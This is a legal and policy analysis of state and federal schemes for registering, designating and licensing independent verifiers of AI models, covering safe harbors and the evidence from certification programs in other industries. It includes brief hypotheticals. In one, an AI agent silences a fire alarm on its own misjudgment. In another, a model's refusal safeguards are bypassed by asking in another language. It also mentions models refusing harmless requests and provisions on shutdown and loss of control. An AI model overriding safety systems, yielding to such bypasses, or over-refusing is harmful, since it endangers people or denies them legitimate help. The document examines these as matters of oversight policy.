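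Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. An auditor may not retaliate against its own staff for reporting. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for any violation and refer it to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and if the agency finds that one has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

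A register that auditors must join, and can be removed from, is close to a license. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes AB 1405 and SB 813 together as a "state licensing process". The group's chief executive urged legislators to pass AB 1405. The main difference from a license is that the agency doesn't judge an auditor's competence before its first audit. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The risk is real, since clients may mistake a registration number for a mark of quality whatever the notice says. But the law allows the agency to adopt further professional standards on competence, and demanding standards would effectively make the register a license.

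A larger gap is that the register covers only audits of a company's internal controls for complying with state law, so a firm that only tests whether models can help make a pathogen could apparently work unregistered. AB 1405 also requires only that auditors give their reports to the client, whereas Illinois requires publication.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It orders the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline, and to open the register of auditors by December 1, 2027. It doesn't place verifiers inside any company. It also doesn't bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, so the register will be optional for its first 13 months.

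The order also gave the agency until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with national experts. It had to consider at least four ideas:

- requiring large frontier developers to host designated IVOs in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations
- having outsiders verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that an IVO considers adequate
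- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check on an ongoing basis
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

Under SB 813, an auditor can do the same work without being designated. The first idea would change this. If every large developer had to host a designated IVO, an undesignated one couldn't take that job, and designation would become a license for it, even if no California law called it one.

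The four outside advisers were Hadfield, Jason Goldman, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency's report came out on November 18. As summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

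The governor's recommendations don't specify that verifiers should work onsite, although testing a model throughout its training would be difficult without continuous access. The recommendations would also have the state decide which standards are adequate, a job that IVOs might have had under the September order. This would fit Hadfield's design if the "baseline standards" turn out to be outcomes, which she already reserves for government, but if they are detailed tests, California would be taking over the work she wanted private regulators to do.

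None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### An auditor that misses a serious fault

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its model will refuse to help anyone make a pathogen. An auditor tests the model in English, sees it refuse, and reports that the developer has kept its promise. Three months later, a researcher shows that the same requests succeed in Portuguese. Nobody has been harmed, but testing in several languages was standard practice and the auditor skipped it.

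| Regime | Could the government have rejected the auditor beforehand? | What could it do to the auditor now? | Could the auditor do the same work next year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority (Illinois SB 315) | No | Nothing under the audit provisions | Yes, if a developer hires it |
| Registration (California AB 1405) | Not expressly | Investigate, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general | No, if removed |
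| Designation (California SB 813) | It could have refused the title | Suspend or end the designation | Yes, without the title |
| License (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | Revoke the license, if the facts fit one of the bill's grounds | No, if revoked |

As the right-hand column shows, California has put its entry test in one law and its power to exclude in another, so designation isn't simply a stronger form of registration. The state examines an IVO's competence before designating it, but an IVO that loses its designation loses only a title, while an auditor removed from the register loses the right to do covered audits.

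In Illinois, the attorney general could pursue the developer for breaking its framework, or perhaps for hiring an auditor without demonstrated competence. But the law excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer would cite its clean audit, so the auditor's mistake might help excuse its client. The best remedy is probably publicity. If the description of the auditor's methods was not redacted, anyone could see that the auditor had tested only in English.

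California's register would work better here, because skipping a standard test violates the duty to follow widely recognized industry standards. Someone would still have to complain, most likely the auditor's own staff, since outsiders might never see the report. The agency might also have to let the auditor stay on the register if it repeated the test properly, which seems fair for one lapse but not for repeated ones.

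A federal licensing office would have the most power but the least flexible penalty. The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides only for revocation, which is too severe for one skipped test, so an official might well do nothing. The office could, however, order another assessment to find out what else the IVO had missed, which would do more for safety than punishing the IVO. That power doesn't depend on a license, so Illinois could give its attorney general the same right to order a second audit.

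Suppose instead that the researcher got past the safeguards with a technique nobody had known about. The auditor did nothing wrong, and neither Californian law would clearly justify action against it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could still lose its license if the flaw left the model's risk unacceptably high. Other auditors mainly need to hear about the technique quickly, which calls for a duty to share findings, with or without licensing.

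### What a license is needed for

Illinois has shown that a state can require audits without licensing auditors. A state can also expose poor methods without licensing, by requiring publication with limits on redaction, and can use a compulsory register to exclude auditors who have proved dishonest or careless.

Liability can also partly substitute for licensing. An auditor that might have to pay for harm it negligently failed to prevent has a reason to be careful, and courts can judge its conduct without a specialized agency. Liability works much better for moderate losses than for catastrophes. An auditor with $20 million in assets and insurance can pay for all of a $10 million loss but only 2% of a $1 billion one. The prospect of ruin might still make it careful, and the Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books.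 But Andersen also faced criminal prosecution, and it collapsed only after investors had lost their money. When a fault could lead to a pandemic, penalizing an auditor afterward is a poor substitute for checking it beforehand.

The strongest reason for a license is therefore that it checks competence before the first audit, and this reason applies mainly to work on catastrophic risks. It is also stronger when a verifier judges whether a developer's framework is good enough than when an auditor checks whether the developer followed it. A court or a second auditor can compare a compliance report with the framework, but there is no such document for checking a judgment of adequacy, so everyone else has to rely more heavily on the verifier. The FRONTIER Act requires a license for judging adequacy but not for auditing compliance, which is about the right place to draw the line. Security is another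 reason for a license, since a verifier with deep access to a frontier model could leak its weights or instructions for misusing it, and no later penalty would undo the leak.

A state could achieve much the same result as licensing by requiring developers to use designated verifiers, as Newsom contemplated in his order. Virginia is considering an explicit license. The Transparency Coalition reports that a 2026 law there directs a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and that legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

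Either way, the public would have to trust the office that decides who is competent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent, were informally reporting to the White House. An administration could favor one developer or punish another through its choice of verifiers. A licensing law could reduce this danger by requiring the office to publish its reasons for each decision and letting rejected applicants appeal to a court.

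## What certification does for a developer in court

A developer that isn't required to hire a verifier needs another reason to pay for one, and the reason legislators have mostly debated is protection from lawsuits. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a condition, such as holding a certificate. California began with a very strong safe harbor in SB 813 and ended with a rule so weak that it barely counts as one. Connecticut has also chosen a weak rule, for a pilot program that starts in October 2027.

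### What an injured person has to prove

Many lawsuits against AI developers would be for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the first version of SB 813. The person who sues, called the plaintiff, must normally prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused their loss. To meet this burden of proof, the plaintiff must persuade a jury that each point is more likely true than not, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

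Suppose a factory uses an AI agent to run its cooling system. The agent wrongly decides that an alarm is faulty and silences it, and a fire spreads to the warehouse next door. The warehouse's owner sues the developer. Her lawyers obtain the developer's records, which show that the agent sometimes silenced alarms in tests before release. The developer replies that this was rare and that its competitors' models did the same. The jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

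When a technology is new, it is hard for a jury to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, because there is little settled practice to compare the developer with. A certificate gives the jury the judgment of someone who examined the model before the harm occurred. The law can treat that judgment as one more piece of evidence, as conclusive, or as something in between.

### Four strengths of protection

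The weakest protection makes the certificate admissible but inconclusive evidence. The developer can show it to the jury, which decides how much weight to give it. The warehouse owner can respond that the verifier never tested how the agent handles alarms, and her burden of proof stays the same. Since a judge might well have admitted the certificate anyway, the rule mainly removes the risk that the judge would exclude it.

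A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care helps a certified developer more the harder it is to overcome. A strong version might require the plaintiff to disprove reasonable care by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

SB 813's presumption was much weaker because contrary evidence could overcome it, and a plaintiff in a negligence case has to introduce evidence of carelessness anyway. The developer's own test records would probably have been enough to overcome it, and the trial would then have continued much as it would have without the presumption. A presumption of care would also have been little help against a claim that doesn't depend on carelessness, such as strict liability for a defective product, if courts treat AI as a product.

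An affirmative defense defeats even a fully proven claim, but the developer must prove that it qualifies. A legislature could make this difficult by requiring the developer to prove, for example, that it had told the verifier about the silenced alarms and had followed the verifier's instructions. SB 813's first version required the developer to prove only that the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, which it could do with one document.

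Immunity means the developer isn't liable for the harm at all. A judge can often dismiss the case at the start, so the warehouse owner might never see the test records. The public might never see them either, and lawsuits are one of the few ways it learns what a company knew about its product. SB 813's original defense was so easy to prove that it would have had much the same effect.

### A $500 million risk under each rule

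An example with invented numbers shows how these rules would affect a developer's decisions. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in harm, and the victims would win in court 60% of the time. The developer's expected liability is 2% × $500 million × 60%, or $6 million. Assume certification would reduce the victims' chance of winning to 55% if it counts only as evidence, 25% if it creates a strong presumption, and zero if it grants immunity.

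The developer is considering a $3 million certificate and a $2 million precaution. The precaution, such as more testing before release, would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The table shows how much each would reduce the developer's expected liability, before subtracting its cost.

| Effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning | Expected liability | Saving from the $3 million certificate | Saving from the $2 million precaution |
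|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 60% | $6 million | None | $3 million |
| Evidence only | 55% | $5.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.75 million |
| Strong presumption | 25% | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Immunity | 0% | $0 | $6 million | $0 |

Considered separately, the certificate saves the developer more than it costs only under the presumption or immunity rule, while the precaution does so only without a certificate or under the evidence rule. Society would benefit from the precaution in every case, because it would avert $5 million in expected harm at a cost of $2 million.

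At these prices, no presumption of any strength would make both the certificate and the precaution worth buying. The certificate is worth buying only if it reduces the victims' chance of winning to 30% or less, but the precaution is worth buying only if that chance is at least 40%.

A developer may also buy a certificate instead of taking the precaution. An uncertified developer that takes the precaution has a total expected cost of $5 million: $2 million for the precaution and $3 million in remaining liability. With a $3 million certificate and the presumption, but no precaution, the total would be $5.5 million, so the developer would choose the precaution. If the certificate's price fell to $2 million, that total would fall to $4.5 million, and the developer would buy the certificate and drop the precaution. This would save the developer $500,000 but double the risk to everyone else.

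A verifier could prevent this by making the precaution a condition of certification. Strong legal protection makes safety depend largely on the verifier's standard, because the developer has little financial reason to do more than the verifier requires. But the verifier could not insist on the precaution at the original price of $3 million, because the developer's total cost with the certificate, the presumption and the precaution would be $6.25 million, more than the $6 million cost of doing nothing.

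The example leaves out some reasons to be careful. A developer that took the precaution would have a better defense in court, so the victims' chance of winning would probably fall along with the risk of harm. Developers also worry about losing customers and attracting regulators. These concerns might justify the precaution even under immunity, but a developer that also had to pay for the harm would gain more from taking it.

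### The case for a safe harbor

One argument for a safe harbor is that it makes liability more predictable. Without one, a developer learns what counted as reasonable care only after a jury has decided, and another jury might disagree. A certification fee is also easier to budget for than a verdict. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises AI companies, wrote that SB 813's first version would reduce regulatory uncertainty, and suggested that companies include certification in their insurance and legal planning.

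This is a real benefit, but clear published standards would provide much of it. As the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out, companies can already cite such standards in court.

A safe harbor also gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 argued that it would encourage companies to meet state-of-the-art requirements for finding and reducing risks. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. That is plausible for a company selling to hospitals or banks, since many software companies already buy security audits because business customers ask for them. It is less plausible for catastrophic risks, because a hospital wants to know whether a model will give its doctors bad advice but has little reason to pay extra for a model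 that won't help a stranger make a pathogen.

The best argument for protecting certified developers from some lawsuits is that liability law is weak against new and very large harms. If a terrorist used a model along with textbooks and websites, victims would struggle to prove that the model had made the difference. Even if they won, they might not be paid in full, because a catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developer has. It could therefore be worth giving up some of the threat of lawsuits in exchange for a competent examination before release.

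But this argument supports a much narrower safe harbor than California's first one, which covered every kind of AI and every kind of accident. Liability works fairly well for a warehouse fire, where the victim is easy to identify and the developer can afford to pay. A legislature that accepted the argument could limit the safe harbor to catastrophic risks, without restricting ordinary lawsuits.

Some scholars would strengthen liability instead. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when a failure causes a smaller harm but could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. These damages go beyond the victim's loss, so the developer would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate the size and likelihood of a disaster that didn't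 happen, and they are no better placed to do so than a licensing official. A safe harbor that blocked lawsuits over the smaller harms would make Weil's approach impossible.

### Victims, deterrence and old certificates

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a safe harbor interferes with both purposes of liability: compensating people for injuries and giving companies a reason to prevent them. One of its examples was a companion chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. SB 243, another bill before the committee, would have let the user's family sue, but under the first version of SB 813 they could have lost that right if a private organization had certified the chatbot.

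A legislature that limits lawsuits could compensate victims through a fund instead. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers in 1986, it set up a federal program, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. SB 813's first version limited lawsuits without offering victims anything in return. A similar fund for AI would be easier to finance for moderate accidents than for catastrophes, which could exhaust any fund that developers could reasonably pay into.

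The committee's staff argued that negligence law gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers for as long as a product is in use, whereas a certified developer could stop once it met the minimum. They said that SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set a floor for safety, while SB 813 would have set a ceiling. "Ceiling" slightly overstates the problem, since a developer could always exceed the verifier's standard, but the numerical example shows why few might choose to.

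The committee also quoted Guido Noto La Diega and Leonardo Bezerra, who argued in a 2024 law journal article that there can be no AI safety without AI liability. They were writing about a proposed European Union directive, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. Their claim goes too far, because inspections, fines and the power to suspend a model can also make a company careful, and for a pandemic they are probably more useful than a lawsuit. But SB 813's first version gave the state none of these powers over developers, so it would have weakened liability without replacing it with a public penalty.

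The most practical objection is that certificates go out of date. A coalition of three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its protection as long as its certificate was still valid on the day of the crash, even if the attorney general had already taken steps to remove the certifying body's designation and that body had begun to withdraw the certificate.

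This problem would be common with frontier models, because developers update them often and outsiders keep finding new ways around their safeguards. A certificate issued in January is poor evidence about a model that the developer changed in May, or about an attack discovered in June. A legislature could make protection lapse automatically after a major change, or when a developer learns of a serious fault and doesn't report it. These conditions would make the safe harbor safer for the public but less predictable, because the parties could argue in court over whether a change was major or a fault was serious.

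### How legal protection has changed conduct elsewhere

Medicine offers some evidence about how people act when nobody can sue them. Active-duty members of the US military generally can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compared the care these groups received and found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

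So immunity seems to change conduct, but not always for the worse. Fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to order tests that do little good, and it could lead AI developers to make their models refuse harmless requests or to run useless evaluations. The finding is less reassuring about catastrophic risks. Without the threat of a lawsuit, doctors still have well-established professional standards to follow, while AI developers are still working theirs out. Researchers can also measure patients' health across thousands of hospital stays, but a small increase in the chance of a rare disaster would not show up in any such data.

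Ohio's 2018 data protection law is closer in design to the AI proposals. It gives a company an affirmative defense in some lawsuits over data breaches if the company had a cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The company has to show that its program conformed, so an old certificate isn't enough by itself. A company that neglects its security can lose the defense. This requirement preserves more of the incentive to be careful than SB 813's first version would have, but it gives the company less certainty, since the quality of its program can become the main issue at trial. The law's effect on security is hard to isolate because companies had other reasons to adopt the same frameworks.

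### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut is the first state to authorize a pilot program for IVOs. The legislature passed the pilot twice in the spring of 2026, first as section 33 of SB 5. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) contains the full text. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) shows that the bill received its public act number on May 11 and the governor's signature on May 27. By then the legislature had passed HB 5222, which repealed section 33 and replaced it. Accounts of the pilot therefore differ. The Institute for Law and AI describes it as part of the state's omnibus AI law, which fits SB 5, while Fathom places it in HB 5222.

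The current text is section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), or Public Act 26-100. The legislature's research office called the two versions "substantially similar" in *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations Regarding Various Statutes* (2026), but the pilot will now start on October 1, 2027 instead of July 1, and end on March 31, 2031 instead of June 30, 2030.

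The first version also required the state's Department of Consumer Protection to sign an agreement with each IVO defining the risks the IVO could verify and setting minimum standards for its audits. The replacement drops the agreement and has each IVO set those standards itself. The department still reviews an applicant's methods before approving it.

California and Connecticut both retreated from stronger protection for developers. Connecticut's SB 5 originally included a "safe harbor program", but the state Senate removed it in the same amendment that added the pilot, according to OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

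The department may approve up to five IVOs. Developers participate voluntarily, and the pilot covers AI models in general, not just frontier models. As in SB 813's January 2026 version, each applicant must propose an acceptable level for every risk it intends to verify, along with measurable targets. A jury might therefore hear that a model met an acceptable level of risk without realizing that the verifier had defined that level.

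Evidence that a model has passed verification, or remains in good standing, is admissible only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by the model, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved for the verification. If an IVO had verified the factory's cooling agent only for resistance to cyberattacks, the agent's developer could not use this rule to introduce the certificate in a case about a silenced alarm.

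The statute guarantees that the jury in a private lawsuit can hear evidence of the verification, but creates no presumption or defense, so the jury decides how much weight to give that evidence. The evidence is inadmissible in enforcement actions by the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption, inference or defense there.

This is the evidence rule from the numerical example, where it saved the developer $500,000. Fathom calls it a "meaningful market incentive", which seems optimistic unless verification is cheap or certificates sway juries more than the example assumes. Fathom also expects companies to value the seal of approval, which may be worth more to many of them than the evidence rule.

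The incentive is even weaker for privacy. The pilot is meant partly to prevent "data privacy harms", so an IVO could verify that a model doesn't reveal personal information. But the evidence rule covers only lawsuits over personal injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help a developer sued only for exposing someone's medical records.

A developer loses the benefit of the rule in three situations:

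- it acted in a willful, wanton or reckless manner
- it materially misrepresented information to the IVO
- it failed to carry out any corrective action that the IVO required.

The last exception is strict. If an IVO required 20 repairs and the developer made 19, the developer could lose the benefit even if the missing repair had nothing to do with the injury. This gives developers a reason to follow all of the IVO's instructions, though less of one if they expect little benefit from the rule.

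The effect of the exceptions isn't entirely clear. OLR reads them as making the evidence inadmissible, but the statute provides only that the evidence rule "shall not apply" to such a developer. Read literally, this would return the developer to ordinary evidence law, under which a judge might admit the certificate. It would also lift the ban on using the certificate in the state's enforcement actions, which the legislature surely didn't intend. OLR's reading makes more sense, but a court might have to settle the question.

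Judges would also face a practical problem. A judge would have to form some view on whether the developer was reckless before deciding whether the jury could see the certificate, even though recklessness may be one of the main questions in the trial.

The rule also covers only evidence that helps the developer. It doesn't address evidence that an IVO refused to verify a model or suspended its verification. If the IVO had suspended the cooling agent's verification a week before the fire, the warehouse owner would have to rely on ordinary evidence law to tell the jury about it. A fairer rule would admit the verifier's findings whichever side they helped. That might make developers more reluctant to hire an IVO, but it would also make a favorable report more believable.

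Connecticut handles old certificates better than California's first version did. Each IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or operating setting, and for suspending verification if necessary. The commissioner of consumer protection can also remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm its program was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the program. This removal rule is fairer to a careful but unlucky IVO than its equivalent in California's 2025 bill, though it requires officials to recognize a deficient program.

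The statute doesn't specify whether a developer can still use a certificate after the IVO that issued it loses its approval. It also doesn't cover lawsuits still under way when the pilot ends in March 2031. Serious injury cases can take years, so this could affect anyone hurt in the pilot's last year or two.

The same delay limits what other states can learn from the pilot. The department must evaluate it by December 31, 2028, and a University of Connecticut institute must report the results to the legislature a month later. The pilot now starts three months later than in the first version, but both deadlines are unchanged, which leaves only 15 months of experience to evaluate. The evaluators should be able to see how many developers joined, but they will probably have few or no verdicts in which a certificate played a part.

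Mock trials could show how much verification lowers a plaintiff's chance of winning. Many mock juries would hear the same case, but only half would learn that the developer had been verified. A fall from 60% to 55% would suggest that letting juries consider verification gives developers little reason to seek it. If the chance fell to 25% instead, this seemingly modest rule of evidence would protect developers about as well as a strong presumption in their favor.

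## Who joins a voluntary certification scheme

Connecticut and California both let developers decide whether to hire an IVO, so the effect on safety depends on which developers join and what they do afterward. Adverse selection occurs if a voluntary scheme mostly attracts the riskiest developers, because they have the most to gain from a certificate. Non-participation occurs if those developers stay out because meeting the standard would cost them too much. Free riding occurs if some members benefit from the certificate without becoming safer. The three problems should be kept separate because fixing one can cause another. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) also treats adverse selection and free riding as separate problems.

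### Two developers and a legal shield

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer expects to pay $2 million a year in damages and a careless one expects to pay $6 million. Certification shields a developer from 75% of this liability, saving the careful developer $1.5 million and the careless one $4.5 million. Meeting a lax standard costs the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $2 million. Meeting a strict standard costs the careless developer $6 million, but still costs the careful one $1 million because that developer already does most of what the standard requires.

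| Scheme | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax standard, no fee | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | Both |
| Lax standard, $1 million fee | −$0.5 million | $1.5 million | Only the careless developer |
| Strict standard, no fee | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million | Only the careful developer |

The liability shield is worth three times as much to the careless developer as to the careful one, so the fee drives out the careful one. The verifier could charge riskier developers more, but if it could measure their risk well enough to do that, it could refuse to certify them instead. The result may be worse than having no scheme, since the careless developer now pays only a quarter of the damages it would otherwise owe.

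Under the strict standard, the careless developer stays outside the scheme and remains fully liable, but the scheme does nothing to make it safer. Even if the standard would make it as safe as its rival, joining would cost it $6 million in compliance and $0.5 million in remaining liability, for a total of $6.5 million, compared with $6 million for staying out.

A standard between these extremes could work. If compliance cost the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $4 million, each would gain $0.5 million by joining, and the careless developer would have to spend that $4 million on safety.

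That assumes members really comply. Suppose the careless developer could fake compliance with $1 million of paperwork, and would lose the whole year's shield if the verifier caught it. Honest compliance would be the better choice only if the chance of getting caught were above two-thirds. Losing the certificate is a weak penalty by itself because it takes away only a benefit the developer hadn't earned. Adding a $10 million fine would lower that threshold to about 21%.

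A commercial reward would attract different members. If certification offered no legal protection but brought each developer $2.5 million in extra profit from new customers, then under the lax standard with the fee, the careful developer would gain $0.5 million and the careless one would lose $0.5 million. Only the careful one would join. Relying on a seal of approval has this advantage as long as the seal is worth about the same to both developers, but it may be worth more to a company that customers would otherwise distrust.

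### Websites with a seal of trust

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found evidence of adverse selection among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. He checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company he served as an advisory board member. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal.

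TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. One company with a TRUSTe seal made advertising software that reinstalled itself after users tried to remove it, sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes before being certified. That is compatible with Edelman's results, because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and didn't restrict software downloads or the volume of email. Some sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have met every condition of the seal. But customers tended to read the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and they could make the same mistake with AI. A school might see that an IVO had verified a chatbot and not notice that it had checked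 only the chatbot's resistance to cyberattacks.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. That rate wasn't statistically significantly lower than the rate for other sites, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, BBBOnLine members were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman's data therefore can't show that this seal identified better sites. The program had issued only 631 certificates when he wrote, and it later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

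TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. Judged by their later behavior, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites then exploited. An early evaluation of a pilot scheme for AI developers could therefore be too favorable if the first to volunteer are the most careful.

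### Chemical plants, before and after outside audits

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association didn't expel any members for failing to comply in the program's first decade.

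King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which fits adverse selection. Members also improved more slowly than other companies, which suggests free riding, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the study controlled for fixed differences between companies.

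Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the second test was weak because it depended on the few plants whose membership changed. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins, they used the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, strict pollution rules at a plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana.

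Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. King and Lenox plausibly suggest that membership reduced the pressure on companies to improve, because it made them look alike to outsiders and gave them something to point to after an accident. A legal shield for certified AI developers would reduce that pressure further.

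Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory for its members from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, 821 plants in all, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare, but they suggest that independent verification may not be enough to fix a weak voluntary code.

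The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, this figure can't show that the Responsible Care program caused the fall.

### ISO 14001 and the value of an inspector

The evidence is more favorable for ISO 14001, an international standard for managing an organization's effects on the environment. A certified site must review those effects, set objectives, assign responsibility for meeting them and have a plan for correcting problems. Outside auditors normally certify the site and return every year. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and getting it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

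Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking the law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Before adjustment, the difference was only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on how well their model adjusted for differences between the facilities that joined and those that didn't.

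Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to join. The predicted chance of joining was about 1.8% for a facility that had been out of compliance half the time, and about 1% for one that had always or never complied. Facilities that received more government inspections were also more likely to join. The benefit of joining seemed slightly larger for facilities with past violations, so a scheme that accepted only companies with perfect records would have excluded some of those it could help most.

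Later research is mixed but leans positive. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies of ISO 14001 and EMAS, a similar European scheme, and found an environmental benefit that was larger for companies with more mature certificates. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) followed 512 multinationals from 2013 to 2022. Certifying all sites rather than none was associated with about 16% lower energy use per unit of output, but with no significant change in emissions per unit of non-renewable energy.

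*Environmental management certification and environmental performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu, 2020) shares two authors with the 2020 review but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. It examined 414 independently verified statements from Spanish organizations registered with EMAS. Only 48% of about 6,700 environmental indicators had improved, and the explanations for the rest suggested that many organizations were doing the bare minimum. The study had no comparison group, so the indicators might have been worse without certification. Still, an organization can evidently pass its audits for years without making much progress.

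These cases suggest that outside checks help but aren't enough. TRUSTe and the early Responsible Care program did little checking and had poor results. Responsible Care later added auditors and still had no measurable effect. Neither Responsible Care nor ISO 14001 set a maximum level of pollution, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a system for reducing emissions without requiring it to reduce them by much.

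The best-documented benefit of ISO 14001 was better compliance with laws that government inspectors already enforced. An audit could help a company find a violation before an inspector did. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work as well if those laws were weaker. But *Covenants with weak swords*, a study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also reduced emissions more than uncertified ones, so the benefit may extend beyond legal compliance.

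For AI, this makes voluntary verification most promising where developers already have a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and an IVO could warn a developer that it was about to violate its framework. The evidence gives less reason to expect that a careless developer would go far beyond its legal duties to earn a seal, which is a large part of what supporters hope for.

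### Ohio, Minnesota and Virginia

Several states have considered schemes that rely at least partly on such a seal. Ohio's HB 628 would set up voluntary verification by licensed IVOs. Fathom director Lauren Wilson told a House committee in March that the mark would work as a "green check" for buyers (Citizen Portal, *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*, 2026). The bill would also offer legal benefits, including a rebuttable presumption in court and opportunities to correct violations, which would be worth most to developers with the most liability. The committee did not vote on the bill at that hearing.

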